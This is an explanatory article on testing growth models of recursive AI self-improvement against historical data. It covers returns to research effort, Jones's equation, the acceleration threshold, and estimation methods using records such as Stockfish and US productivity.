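# Empirical tests of recursive self-improvement growth models against historical series

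## What does it mean to test a growth model of self-improving AI against history?

Recursive self-improvement is a process in which AI systems help to build better AI systems, which then do the same. A growth model is a set of equations linking the pace of AI progress to the amount of research and the level AI has already reached. For some values of the constants in those equations, progress speeds up without limit, while for others it slows down even if AI does all the work. Theory alone does not determine the constants, so researchers check which values fit historical records, such as the strength of chess programs or the computation needed to train a language model.

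### Good's argument and its missing premise

The idea goes back to the statistician I. J. Good. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), he imagined a machine that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so this machine could design better machines than people can. Good wrote that there would then "unquestionably" be an "intelligence explosion".

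The argument gives a reason to think that a better successor is possible at each step, but it doesn't establish how large the step is or how long it takes. The philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, reconstructed the argument premise by premise and named the assumption it most depends on, the proportionality thesis: an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the capacity to design intelligent systems. This thesis might fail. Chalmers imagined a 10 per cent gain in intelligence that yields only a 5 per cent gain in the next generation, then 2.5 per cent, and so on. However many generations followed, intelligence would never rise more than about 21 per cent above its starting point.

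Proportionate gains are still not enough for an explosion, which also depends on how long each generation takes to build. Suppose that each generation of machines is 10 per cent better than the last and that the first takes a year to build. If every later generation also takes a year, capability grows at a steady 10 per cent a year. If each generation takes 20 per cent longer than the one before, improvement never stops, but the first ten generations take 26 years and the next ten take 161. If each takes 20 per cent less time, infinitely many generations fit into five years. Good's conclusion needs something like this last case, in which each improvement makes the next one come sooner as well as making it possible.

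The growth rate would also rise if each step brought a larger percentage gain than the last, even with a fixed interval between steps. But *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), a mathematical study from the research group Forethought, shows that capability can become infinite in finite time only if the time each loop takes shrinks towards zero.

*Against the singularity hypothesis* (Thorstad, 2022) argues that the hypothesis rests on implausible growth assumptions. The Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of that paper includes a rough historical test. The number of transistors in the best circuits rose from 3,500 in 1972 to 114 billion in 2022, but computers plainly did not become 33 million times more intelligent. This counts against the idea that intelligence rises in line with hardware. It is much weaker evidence about the returns to AI research, and it relies on a scale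 of intelligence that nobody has agreed on. Chalmers conceded that an argument of this kind can succeed on one measure and fail when that measure is rescaled.

### Yudkowsky's proposal

Eliezer Yudkowsky, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, wanted to make the dispute one that evidence could settle. His *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013) framed the question as one of "returns on cognitive reinvestment", meaning how much additional thinking capacity comes from using existing capacity to improve itself. He illustrated this with the first nuclear reactor, built in Chicago in 1942, whose behaviour depended on k, the average number of new neutrons each neutron produced through fission. The reaction dies away when k is below 1 and grows when k is above 1. At k = 1.0006, the neutron level doubled every two minutes. Enrico Fermi understood neutrons well enough to calculate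 beforehand roughly how many layers of uranium would take k past 1. Yudkowsky wrote that nobody understands cognitive algorithms that well, so the most one can hope to learn is something cruder, such as whether the process falls above or below 1.

All sides of the debate were already citing history. People who expected a fizzle pointed out that many search problems require exponentially more computing power for linear gains in performance. Others took the roughly exponential growth of the world economy as the natural precedent, while Yudkowsky leaned on human evolution. He listed about a dozen such records and found that their shapes differ. In chess, multiplying a program's computing power by a constant factor adds a roughly constant number of rating points; in chipmaking, exponentially growing investment has produced exponentially growing performance. He concluded that no single law of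 returns covers them all, and that picking the precedent that most resembles AI does not settle the debate. Because all the records are true, a good model has to be compatible with every one of them, which requires separating the inputs. For this purpose, chess strength should be measured as a function of computing power and of the accumulated hours that engineers have spent on the algorithms, since a chart of strength by calendar year is of little use.

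Under the proposal, each party writes its position as a return-on-investment curve, a function that gives the output for any cumulative investment. It then states how the curve relates to measured history, precisely enough to compare the two directly, and adds any further assumptions, such as that the curve has no sudden kink. Some curves will fail this comparison. Suppose efficiency rises by one equal step for every tenfold increase in cumulative research. If cumulative research has grown tenfold each decade, efficiency should have gone from 10 to 11 to 12 over two decades. A record of regular doublings rules that curve out. Anyone who still wants to use it for AI has to openly defend the claim that returns worsen just as machines take over the research.

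Yudkowsky distinguished this from fitting one best curve, which he thought would imply more knowledge than anyone has. He wanted to keep every curve that the evidence doesn't rule out and see which conclusions they share. The work would start by examining each position separately, then build a common table showing which assumptions lead to which outcomes and which observations are hard to reconcile with those assumptions. In the most ambitious stage, researchers would give simpler curves more initial weight, update the weights on the historical evidence, and check how much the answer changes when the model changes slightly. He thought the whole project would take at least a doctoral thesis.

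Still, he wrote that even the complete version would give "mostly qualitative yes-or-no answers" to a few questions. It would not predict when an intelligence explosion would happen, because that depends on several unknown quantities. He had some hope of learning how steep the curve of self-improvement is near human level, but little hope of good data on how much a project gains from smarter researchers compared with a thousand times the computing power. He already believed that historical evidence falsifies most regular curves that avoid an explosion, but he guessed that early modelling attempts would more probably be inconclusive.

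Testing against history can rule out curves that are badly wrong, as in the logarithmic example, but it is poor at distinguishing similar ones. Those distinctions matter most here, because a return slightly below 1 and a return slightly above 1 imply almost the same past and diverge only once AI does the research. Most later work therefore tries to estimate the return as a number.

### Three meanings of recursive self-improvement

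Writers use "recursive self-improvement" for quite different conditions, so a researcher can easily test for one and report finding another. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) complain about this in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* and distinguish several of the conditions.

In its loosest sense, recursive self-improvement means only that AI contributes to AI research. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* used the term this way in May 2026, when it reported that the AI company Anthropic saw early signs of AI speeding up AI development. A month later, Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reserved the term for a system that designs and develops its own successor with full autonomy, and stated that no such system existed yet. By then Anthropic's model Claude was writing more than 80 per cent of the code the company merged into its codebase, which counts as recursive self-improvement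 only in the looser sense.

Full automation of research is a separate condition. Cunningham and colleagues say that research is automatable once AI can make improvements at least as good as those of human researchers at the same cost, though companies might still employ people because of regulation or slow adoption. If AI does all the research, the result is a closed loop in which research effort rises with the efficiency of AI, because more efficient software lets the same chips run more AI researchers.

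Self-sustaining acceleration means that the growth rate of AI efficiency or capability rises while all outside inputs, such as people and chips, stay fixed. Progress that speeds up because companies buy more chips does not qualify.

One of these conditions can hold without the others. AI can write most of a company's code while human review limits the pace, a bottleneck Anthropic says it has encountered. A fully automated laboratory can slow down if ideas become harder to find faster than AI adds research capacity, which is why Cunningham and colleagues hold that Good's explosion may not follow from his premises. Acceleration could also begin before automation is complete, if partial help from AI is strong enough. Historical tests of growth models test for acceleration, and they need quantities that researchers can track over many years.

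### Efficiency, effort and elasticity

The usual measure of output is algorithmic efficiency, the inverse of the computation needed to reach a fixed level of performance. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019. By 2026, better algorithms had made it possible to match GPT-2's skill at predicting text with 1/700 of the training computation, a 700-fold rise in efficiency.

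A model built on efficiency doesn't require a definition of intelligence. But as *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* points out, such a model describes an efficiency explosion, in which there are ever more AI workers of the same quality. Since AI could also work on making itself cleverer, the model may understate what is possible.

Research effort is the combined input to research in a given period, including people, AI labour and computing power for experiments.

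Both quantities grow by multiplication, so researchers compare them on a logarithmic scale, where equal distances stand for equal ratios and the distance from 1 to 2 is the same as from 100 to 200. A 700-fold gain over seven years becomes about nine and a half doublings, or one every nine months. The slope is the growth rate, so steady percentage growth gives a straight line and accelerating growth gives a line that bends upwards. In natural logarithms, a quantity that doubles every year has a growth rate of 0.69 a year, and one that triples has 1.10.

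An elasticity is the percentage change in an output when one input increases by one per cent and the others stay the same. With an elasticity of 0.5, increasing the input by one per cent raises output by about half a per cent, and doubling the input raises output by about 41 per cent.

Suppose a program needs half as much computation each year for the same task, while the team working on it triples each year. The continuous growth rates are ln 2 ≈ 0.69 for efficiency and ln 3 ≈ 1.10 for team size. Their ratio is 0.63, so over the long run, a 1 per cent increase in research effort has gone with a 0.63 per cent increase in efficiency. When both rates stay constant for years, this ratio is an estimate of r, the returns to research effort.

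The ratio r determines whether self-improvement speeds up or slows down, which Good's argument leaves open. The managers had to triple the team to get each doubling of efficiency on time. If AI replaces the team and the stock of chips is fixed, a doubling of efficiency only doubles the number of AI researchers. That is less than the tripling needed, so each doubling takes longer than the last, and the program keeps improving itself, but more and more slowly. If the team had needed to grow by only half each year to keep the doublings on time, r would be about 1.7. Doubling the AI workforce would then be more than enough for the next doubling to arrive on time, and each doubling would come sooner than the one before. The threshold between slowing down and speeding up is r = 1.

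### Why the test is indirect

The move from a human team to an AI workforce in that example was an assumption. The team had grown because someone hired people, not because the program improved. Nearly all the historical data likewise come from research done by people, and include almost no cases in which a system did the research that improved it. Better chess programs did not write their successors, and, as Yudkowsky observed, human brains of essentially constant design produced all recorded technological progress. A relation measured under one arrangement may not hold under another, a problem economists call the Lucas critique, after Robert Lucas.

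A modeller who applies a historical r to a closed loop has to assume that AI research effort affects discovery as human effort did. Cunningham and colleagues make this assumption explicitly, combining human researchers, AI researchers and experimental computing power into one quantity so that they can calibrate the effect of AI with historical data on people. The modeller also has to know how much research effort a better AI adds. The example above assumed that doubled efficiency means doubled effort, but Cunningham and colleagues found almost no usable evidence on this point for real systems. The true figure could be well below double if experiments run short of chips or if some decisions still need human judgement, and above double if AI researchers become more able as well as more numerous. A historical r of 1.2 would therefore not prove that a closed loop accelerates, and an r of 0.8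 would not rule it out.

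## What does each candidate growth curve predict?

The threshold r = 1 comes from an equation that the economist Charles Jones proposed in 1995 to describe technological progress in general. In Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?*, an article from a research institute that tracks trends in AI, the equation takes this form:

growth rate of A = (1/A) · dA/dt = θ · A^(−β) · E^λ

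A is algorithmic efficiency, E is research effort, and θ is a constant that sets the overall scale. The parallel-effort exponent λ is the percentage by which discovery speeds up when effort rises by one per cent at a given moment. It is usually below 1, because people working at the same time duplicate some of each other's results. With λ = 0.6, doubling the team makes progress 52 per cent faster.

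The difficulty exponent β is the percentage by which the growth rate falls for each 1 per cent rise in efficiency, with effort held fixed. With β = 0.5, each doubling of efficiency cuts the growth rate by 29 per cent if the team stays the same size. The growth rate falls because each idea can be found only once, and the easy ones tend to be found first. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, gives the example of removing duplicated text from training data, an easy improvement that can be made only once.

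If the team's size is fixed, the growth rate of efficiency therefore falls over time whenever β is positive. To keep it constant, effort must rise just fast enough to offset the growing difficulty, which happens when λ times the growth rate of E equals β times the growth rate of A. Efficiency then grows λ/β times as fast as effort, and this ratio is r, the returns to research effort.

Steady progress in the past is therefore compatible with any r. If companies expand their research by a constant percentage each year, a field settles into exponential growth whether r is 0.5 or 2, and r affects only how much hiring a given growth rate takes.

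### Closing the loop

In a closed loop with a fixed stock of computing power, c, research effort is proportional to efficiency: E = c · A. Substituting this into Jones's equation gives:

growth rate of A = θ · A^(−β) · (c · A)^λ = θ · c^λ · A^(λ−β)

Since θ and c are constant, the growth rate is proportional to A^(λ−β), and there are three possibilities:

- If λ is less than β, so that r is below 1, the growth rate falls as efficiency rises. Progress continues for ever but keeps slowing.
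- If λ equals β, so that r is exactly 1, the growth rate stays the same and efficiency grows exponentially.
- If λ is greater than β, so that r is above 1, the growth rate rises with efficiency. This is hyperbolic growth, which reaches infinity at a finite date.

The derivation requires A to measure how efficiently an AI system uses computing power when it runs, since that determines how many AI researchers the chips can run. It also assumes that research is purely mental work, and Epoch AI warns that this overstates the case for acceleration if progress also depends on computing power for experiments.

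The date of divergence follows from the reciprocal of the growth rate, which is the time efficiency would take to grow by a factor of e (about 2.7) at the current pace. A one per cent rise in A raises the growth rate by λ−β per cent. It follows that this e-fold time shrinks by exactly λ−β years with every year that passes. If λ−β is positive, the e-fold time eventually reaches zero, and at that moment the equation gives an infinite efficiency:

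time to divergence = 1 / [(λ−β) × starting growth rate]

### Same returns, different speeds

Take a closed loop in which efficiency is at first tripling every year. The e-fold time is then 1/ln 3, or 0.91 years.

With λ = 0.6 and β = 0.5, r is 1.2. The e-fold time shrinks by 0.1 years each year, so it reaches zero after about nine years. The first doubling takes a little over seven months, and each later doubling takes 2^(−0.1), or about 0.93, times as long as the one before.

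With λ = 0.12 and β = 0.1, r is again 1.2, but λ−β is only 0.02. Each doubling takes nearly 99% as long as the one before, and divergence takes about 45 years.

With λ = 0.4 and β = 0.5, r is 0.8 and λ−β is −0.1. The growth rate halves once efficiency has risen 1,024-fold, because 1,024 to the power −0.1 is one half. This also takes about nine years, and efficiency is still growing by more than 70 per cent a year at the end.

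Efficiency, as a multiple of its starting level, would develop as follows:

| Years in the closed loop | λ−β = 0.1 (r = 1.2) | λ−β = 0.02 (r = 1.2) | λ−β = 0 (r = 1) | λ−β = −0.1 (r = 0.8) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.2 | 3.0 | 3 | 2.8 |
| 3 | 55 | 30 | 27 | 17 |
| 6 | 47,000 | 1,200 | 730 | 160 |
| 9.1 | infinite | 70,000 | 22,000 | 1,024 |

The growth curves for an explosion and a fizzle differ by less than 15 per cent after one year, but 300-fold after six. The one-year difference would be hard to detect in any real measure of software progress.

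So r gives only the direction of change. A forecast also needs the speed, which depends on λ−β and the starting growth rate. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, calculate that with r between 1.2 and 1.9, the pace of AI progress would rise tenfold within about 1.5 years of full automation, provided r held steady and no other bottleneck appeared. On a hyperbola, the growth rate reaches ten times its starting value after nine-tenths of the time to divergence. That would take about eight years in the faster of the two examples with r = 1.2 and 41 years in the slower one. The 1.5-year figure therefore also depends on assumptions about λ, β and the initial pace.

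### Speed-ups that do not need r above 1

Replacing human researchers with AI may itself cause a jump in the growth rate, because the AI workforce could be much larger than the human one from the start. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025) models a company that replaces each researcher with 30 equally capable AI systems, each thinking 30 times as fast as a person. It assumes that software progress would immediately become 2 to 32 times faster, with a median of 8, based on surveys, simple economic models and considerable judgement.

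If the growth rate in the example with r = 0.8 first jumps eightfold, progress starts slowing immediately after the jump but takes eight years to fall back to the old rate of tripling each year. By then efficiency has risen a billion-fold, and people living through those years would probably call it an explosion. A sudden rise in the growth rate is therefore weak evidence about r. The relevant evidence is whether the rate keeps rising after the jump.

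Growth in the number of chips can also hide a low r. If AI does all the research and the number of chips grows at a constant rate, a loop with r below 1 settles at a steady growth rate instead of fading. That rate is r/(1−r) times the growth rate of the chips, or four times when r is 0.8. This is why the condition for self-sustaining acceleration assumes a fixed number of chips.

### Ceilings

No real program can become infinitely efficient, so hyperbolic growth must eventually stop. Forethought models this by lowering r by the same amount at every doubling until it reaches zero at the efficiency ceiling. It places the ceiling 6 to 16 orders of magnitude above the efficiency at which AI takes over research, and calls this range the largest uncertainty in the model.

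Progress starts to slow long before efficiency nears the ceiling. If r starts at 1.2 and falls by the same amount with each doubling, it passes 1 after a sixth of the doublings. Suppose efficiency can improve by ten orders of magnitude, or about 33 doublings, and λ stays at 0.6. Progress then accelerates for between five and six doublings, a gain of less than fiftyfold, and the doubling time shrinks by about a fifth, from a little over seven months to a little under six. After about eleven doublings, the pace is back to its starting level. If r started at 3, progress would accelerate for two-thirds of the doublings.

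That result depends heavily on the assumption that r falls steadily from the start. If r stayed at 1.2 until efficiency was close to the limit, the acceleration would last much longer. Forethought concedes that its model of the decline could be too aggressive or too conservative.

Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, gets the same rise and fall from a different equation, in which research becomes infinitely hard as capability nears the limit of the current approach. A new architecture or training method would raise that limit. Each new approach could then start another burst of acceleration, so the end of one burst would not show that self-improvement was finished.

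### Spurts and missing tasks

AI might also speed up only some parts of its own development. Cunningham and colleagues consider this very likely, and expect it to produce temporary growth spurts. Their example is a program with two necessary processes, only one of which AI can improve. If each uses 50 units of computation, cutting that one's use tenfold brings the total from 100 units to 55, a 1.8-fold gain in efficiency. Cutting it a hundredfold brings the total to 50.5, and no improvement to that process alone can double overall efficiency.

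A component can also reach its own limit. If the low-level code that runs calculations on a chip already achieves 50 per cent of what the hardware allows, its performance can double only once more. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most where results are easy to check, such as in reducing the cost of running a model, and less in designing new architectures.

Even a lasting acceleration in efficiency may not spread to other abilities. AI could become superb at optimising code while its progress in work that is harder to measure stayed slow for lack of data. Measured algorithmic efficiency would then accelerate while economic output did not, so someone who looked only at output would miss the feedback loop.

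Tadepalli applies the idea of a bottleneck to research. In this model, research consists of many tasks, all necessary to some degree, and AI can do a growing share of them. AI has to improve in both *efficiency*, the amount of research work it gets out of each chip on the tasks it can do, and *capability*, the share of tasks it can do.

If only efficiency improves, people become the bottleneck. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily more of one task makes up for less of another. When σ is 0.5 and AI can do nine-tenths of the tasks, even unlimited AI labour raises research output to no more than 100 times what the people would produce alone. Halving the share of tasks left to people quadruples that limit. If only capability improves, a fixed amount of AI labour spreads over more tasks.

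Tadepalli shows that acceleration lasts only if efficiency and capability both improve fast enough. Let η be the percentage rise in AI labour per chip, and μ the percentage fall in the human-only share of tasks, for each one per cent advance in AI technology. The efficiency condition is λη > β, and the capability condition is λμ > (1−σ)β. If technology is measured by efficiency, η is 1 and the efficiency condition becomes r > 1. The capability condition must also hold, but a historical series of efficiency gains provides no information about it. Although the model never reaches full automation, growth can still explode provided the human-only share shrinks quickly enough.

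### Crowding and delay

Because λ is constant, Jones's equation also implies that a large enough research team could make progress arbitrarily fast, which is hard to believe. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, objects that no number of engineers with today's tools could double a factory's productivity in ten minutes, since they have to find, install and test each change before they can build on it.

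Trammell's model adds a stock of "parallelization technology", which covers whatever lets researchers divide up work and combine the results, such as software that coordinates teams of AI agents. Useful research effort at any moment is the smaller of the effort available and the effort this technology can absorb. If the technology keeps up with the growing AI workforce, the standard prediction still holds. If it grows more slowly than the workforce but faster than the technological frontier, growth still explodes, but more slowly. If it improves only fast enough to sustain exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate without making it accelerate indefinitely.

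In Trammell's model, an r below 1 still rules out an explosion on fixed inputs, but an r above 1 is no longer enough to imply one. Trammell also thinks a shortage of researchers has usually held back progress more than any difficulty in coordinating them, so historical data provide little evidence about the missing quantity.

Time lags also limit the loop. An improvement helps research only after a company has tested it, trained a new model with it and deployed that model, and Chan and colleagues note that a training run can take three months or more. Burtsev includes this delay in a growth model with a "reproduction number", like that of an epidemic. This number is the strength of the feedback from AI capability to research, divided by the rate at which further research gets harder. A small improvement leads to larger ones over successive development cycles if the number is above 1, but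 its effect dies away if the number is below 1.

For Jones's equation with a delay, the reproduction number is λ/β, or r, so the delay doesn't move the threshold. It does change the curve above the threshold. Suppose today's AI researchers have the efficiency that AI had reached six months ago. That efficiency was finite, so research over the next six months is finite too. The same reasoning applies to every later period, so the curve no longer has a vertical asymptote. With r = 1.2, the number of doublings so far eventually grows by about 20 per cent every six months, which is still much faster than exponential growth.

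Burtsev's model also distinguishes fast progress from self-amplifying progress. More money or researchers speed up progress without changing the reproduction number, while a system that has just crossed the threshold may accelerate too gently for anyone to notice. In one illustrative simulation without feedback, AI takes 24 years to reach a level representing general intelligence and 96 to reach one representing superintelligence. Feedback can matter a great deal even if it never crosses the threshold, in this case cutting the times to 21 and 74 years. The strongest feedback Burtsev tries cuts them to 4.5 and just under 5 years. No measurements of feedback strength exist, so Burtsev chose values to illustrate different regimes, and the resulting times are not forecasts.

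### Loops through several sectors

Better AI may also help design better chips, which run more AI, and may earn money that pays for more of both. A sector that would slow down by itself can accelerate when it is connected to others in this way. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) derive a condition for any number of connected sectors in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, a working paper of the US National Bureau of Economic Research.

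For each pair of sectors, the modeller asks how much faster one improves when the other is one per cent more advanced. "Faster" refers here to the absolute pace, dA/dt, rather than the percentage growth rate. For a single closed loop the answer is 1 − β + λ per cent, which is more than 1 exactly when r is more than 1. With several sectors, the answers form a square grid of numbers, or matrix. Here is an invented example for software and chips:

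| | Software 1% better | Chips 1% better |
|---|---|---|
| Pace of software improvement | +0.9% | +0.2% |
| Pace of chip improvement | +0.2% | +0.8% |

Software has an entry of 0.9 and chips have an entry of 0.8, so the growth rate of either would fall on its own. But suppose that software improves by 1 per cent and chips by 0.78 per cent. The pace of software improvement then rises by 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.78, or about 1.06 per cent, and the pace of chip improvement by 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.78, or about 0.82 per cent. In both sectors, the percentage increase in pace is about 1.06 times the percentage increase in level, so both growth rates rise.

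That factor of 1.06 is the largest eigenvalue of the matrix. An eigenvalue is the factor by which a matrix scales a combination of changes without altering their proportions. Cunningham and colleagues restate Davidson and colleagues' result that growth accelerates when the largest eigenvalue is above 1. If the links between software and chips were 0.1 instead of 0.2, the eigenvalue would be 0.96 and growth in both sectors would slow. Whether growth accelerates in this example therefore depends on the links between the sectors, which an estimate of r for software alone leaves out.

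A similar condition applies to income. World Commerce Review's *Supercharging AI into explosive growth* states that growth is explosive when every dollar the economy spends on running AI ultimately returns more than a dollar in output. In principle, this loop could run even without better algorithms, if more capable AI raised output and the extra output paid for enough chips and data to make AI more capable still. Cunningham and colleagues point out that testing for these economic loops requires five more elasticities, including the response of output to AI capability, for which they found little direct evidence.

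In a simulation calibrated to trends in AI progress, Davidson and colleagues find that fully automating software research and 5 per cent of the work in other sectors leads to a singularity within six years. They also find that bottlenecks do not prevent this if automation advances fast enough. Their simulation includes feedback loops well beyond software, so an r slightly below 1 for software would not refute their result.

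Burtsev applies the same mathematics to rival laboratories. Each may be below the threshold on its own, but the group can be above it if the laboratories learn enough from one another. Conclusions about the industry drawn from one company's data could then be wrong.

### What the records could show

Some of these curves make predictions about research by people, while others differ from the simple loop only once AI does part of the work.

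| Curve | Past pattern that would support it | Past pattern that would count against it | Could it appear before AI does the research? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slowing (r below 1) | Effort grows faster than efficiency over a long period of steady progress | Efficiency grows faster than effort over such a period | The ratio can. The slowdown cannot while human effort keeps growing steadily |
| Exponential (r = 1) | Efficiency and effort grow at the same rate | A lasting gap between the two rates | The ratio can, but no measurement is exact enough to confirm it |
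| Hyperbolic (r above 1) | Efficiency grows faster than effort | Effort grows faster than efficiency | The ratio can. Acceleration with people and chips held fixed cannot |
| Ceiling on efficiency | The same effort yields ever smaller gains, and r falls, as a program nears a known limit | r stays constant over many doublings, or efficiency passes the supposed limit | Yes, in mature fields |
| Temporary spurt | Growth rises and falls back, while the components that did not improve take up more of the total cost | Faster growth lasts, with gains in every major component | Yes for spurts in general; those caused by AI need partial automation |
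| Human tasks as bottleneck | AI labour becomes plentiful, but research output levels off and people spend their time on a few remaining tasks | Output keeps pace with AI labour, and the human share of tasks shrinks quickly | Only once AI does a substantial share of the tasks |
| Limits on parallel work | λ falls as teams become very large | λ stays constant while teams grow many times over | Partly, but human teams may be too small to reach the limit |
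| Delayed feedback | Each new AI generation raises research productivity after a lag, and by more than the last | Research productivity does not respond to new generations, even after a lag | Only once AI contributes to research |
| Loops through several sectors | Progress in each sector measurably speeds up research in the others | The links are too weak to bring the largest eigenvalue above 1 | Existing links can, such as better chips helping software; those created by automation cannot |

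## How is a rate of return extracted from a historical series?

Under balanced growth, efficiency grows r times as fast as research effort. The simplest estimate of r therefore needs only two numbers, the growth rate of efficiency, g_A, and the growth rate of effort, g_E:

r = λ/β = g_A / g_E

Three invented cases, with the growth rates in natural logarithms, show how this works:

| Efficiency each year | Effort each year | g_A / g_E | r |
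|---|---|---|---|
| triples | triples | 1.10 / 1.10 | 1 |
| triples | doubles | 1.10 / 0.69 | 1.58 |
| rises 2.5-fold | triples | 0.92 / 1.10 | 0.83 |

In a closed loop, progress would continue at a constant pace in the first case, speed up in the second and slow down in the third. The first and third cases differ only in annual efficiency growth, 3-fold versus 2.5-fold, so a modest measurement error can move r across the threshold. Using plain percentages instead of logarithms would also change r. In the second case, dividing 200 by 100 would give 2 instead of 1.58.

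Tadepalli offers another interpretation of r, as the number of times efficiency doubles each time cumulative research doubles. When research effort grows at a constant rate, the cumulative total eventually grows at the same rate, so both interpretations give the same number. In the second case, effort doubles ten times over ten years, and efficiency doubles nearly sixteen times.

### Why the ratio gives no speed

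An r of 1.2 could come from λ = 0.6 and β = 0.5, or from λ = 0.12 and β = 0.1. If effort doubles every year under balanced growth, efficiency rises 2.3-fold every year with either pair, so more data of this kind cannot distinguish them. But in the closed loops of the previous section, efficiency became infinite after nine years with the first pair and after 45 years with the second.

To estimate the exponents separately, a researcher needs a record in which effort departs from its trend, and steady records contain few such departures. If effort suddenly jumps, λ determines how much progress speeds up at first, and β determines how quickly that gain wears off.

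In *Estimating Idea Production*, Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024) compared the number of US researchers with US total factor productivity, which is output per unit of labour and capital combined. The two series rose so closely together from 1948 to 2014, with a correlation of 0.974, that the 67 annual figures were only about as useful for separating λ from β as three independent ones. They estimated λ at 1.33 and β at 5.42, with standard errors of about 0.8 and 2.5. They estimated the ratio λ/β much more precisely, at about 0.25 with a standard error of 0.06, provided that λ is positive.

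That proviso matters because the estimate of λ was not significantly different from zero at the usual level, so the data gave only weak evidence that the number of researchers affected productivity at all. Any two series that rise together will yield a growth ratio, whether or not one causes the other.

### The bias when growth is not balanced

Taking logarithms of Jones's equation and differentiating with respect to time shows how the growth rate of efficiency itself changes:

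proportional change in g_A per year = λ · g_E − β · g_A

Under balanced growth the right-hand side is zero, which gives the simple ratio. Otherwise the ratio differs from r by a known amount:

g_A / g_E = r − (proportional change in g_A per year) / (β · g_E)

The ratio is therefore too low while progress is accelerating and too high while it is slowing.

Suppose that λ is 0.6 and β is 0.5, and that research effort has doubled every year for a long time. Efficiency rises 2.3-fold a year, and the ratio correctly gives r = 1.2. New funding then lets effort triple every year. The ratio immediately drops to 0.76, because effort is growing faster but efficiency growth has not yet responded. An analyst who trusted the ratio would predict that a closed loop slows down, although r is still 1.2. If effort growth had instead slowed from tripling to doubling, the ratio would have jumped to 1.9.

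The error fades as efficiency catches up, at a speed that depends on the exponents. Three years after the new funding arrives, the ratio is back to 1.11, whereas with λ = 0.12 and β = 0.1 it would have reached only 0.86. This fits a general result Erdil and colleagues derive: when effort rises continuously, the ratio approaches the true r as λ becomes large.

For the chess engine Stockfish, by contrast, dividing the growth rate of efficiency by that of effort overstates the return, r. Efficiency grew by 55 per cent a year, while effort, measured by the number of tests run on proposed changes, grew by 23 per cent. The ratio is 2.4, but a fit to the whole series gives λ = 0.39, β = 0.48 and an r of only 0.83. With these values, the equation for the change in g_A gives 0.39 × 0.23 − 0.48 × 0.55, or about −0.17. The fitted model therefore implies that the growth rate was falling by about 17 per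 cent a year, which is why the simple ratio is nearly three times the fitted r.

Correcting the ratio requires both a measure of how fast progress is speeding up and a value for β, which can't be estimated from a steady record. Just after the funding increase in the example, the growth rate of efficiency is rising by 24 per cent a year. An analyst who assumes β = 0.5 recovers the true value of 1.2, while one who assumes β = 1 gets 0.98.

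Cunningham and colleagues consider balanced growth a reasonable approximation for the past because algorithmic progress has been fairly smooth. They do not expect it to hold if AI starts to speed up its own development, so the ratio is least reliable when people would most like to use it. They list measuring returns away from balanced growth as future work.

### Fitting a full series

With frequent measurements, researchers can fit Jones's equation directly, without assuming balanced growth. Under the equation, the increase in A^β over any interval is proportional to the sum of E^λ over that interval. Two successive measurements of efficiency and the record of effort between them therefore give one equation in the unknown constants. The model has three constants, λ, β and θ, so researchers need at least four measurements of efficiency, and more if progress is partly random.

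Since real progress is partly random, Erdil and colleagues treated the increase in efficiency over each interval as a random draw whose typical size depends on effort and on the efficiency already reached. For Stockfish they also allowed sudden upward jumps, because the engine improved abruptly in 2020 when it gained a neural network for judging positions. They then used maximum likelihood, a method that finds the constants that make the observed series most probable. To estimate the uncertainty, they repeated the fit on 100 artificial versions of the data.

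This procedure can also test whether the chosen measure of effort matters. The researchers fitted two models to the first 80 per cent of the Stockfish data, one with λ free and one with λ fixed at zero, so that effort had no influence. The remaining 20 per cent was about 16 times as probable under the first model as under the second. That is some evidence that testing effort drives progress, but they thought other controls or a different model could overturn this result.

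Erdil and colleagues could estimate the exponents λ and β separately from the full Stockfish series because testing effort rose and fell instead of following the same smooth trend as efficiency. But they found that the estimates of λ, β and r change substantially with how randomness is modeled, and theory gives little guidance on that choice. A model can, for example, treat luck as independent for each piece of research or as shared by all research done in the same month.

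### Updating on a single growth rate

Most software has no such series. A study may report only that efficiency doubled every two years over two decades. A single average cannot determine λ, β, θ and the size of the random fluctuations, so Erdil and colleagues used Bayesian inference. They began with a prior, a probability distribution representing beliefs about the unknowns before seeing the data, and updated it using the average growth rate. They applied this method to computer vision, reinforcement learning and two kinds of mathematical solver, measuring effort by the number of people who had published on each subject.

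Their prior was deliberately vague. It treated λ and β as independent, each with a median of 1 and a 90 per cent range from 0.08 to 12.7. The implied prior for r also had a median of 1, with a 90 per cent range from 0.027 to 37.5, so half of the prior probability was on accelerating growth (r > 1).

A single growth rate narrowed these ranges considerably. For linear programming, a common type of optimisation problem, the range for r shrank to between 0.25 and 3.1. Much of this narrowing depends on another part of the prior, the expected initial pace of progress. For each possible λ and β, Erdil and colleagues centred the initial growth rate of efficiency on its balanced-growth value, λ/β times the growth rate of effort, so the simple ratio is built into the prior. Without an assumption like this, one growth rate would provide almost no information about r, because a suitable θ could account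 for any amount of progress.

The assumption also means that when efficiency grows much more slowly than the prior implies, the update attributes part of the shortfall to a low r. In all four fields, the resulting median lies between the prior's median of 1 and the simple ratio. For linear programming, the simple ratio is 1.51 and the median is 1.08.

The model's main advantage over the simple ratio is that it gives an explicit range of uncertainty, but that range assumes the model is right. Epoch AI notes in its account of the work that nobody can test how well a model fits a single data point, and therefore gives more weight to the Stockfish estimate than to the other four.

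### Combining people and chips

All these methods require a single series for research effort, but AI companies use several inputs that grow at different rates. Cunningham and colleagues combine people, experimental compute and the compute that runs AI researchers into one series. They weight each input's growth rate by its share of research spending.

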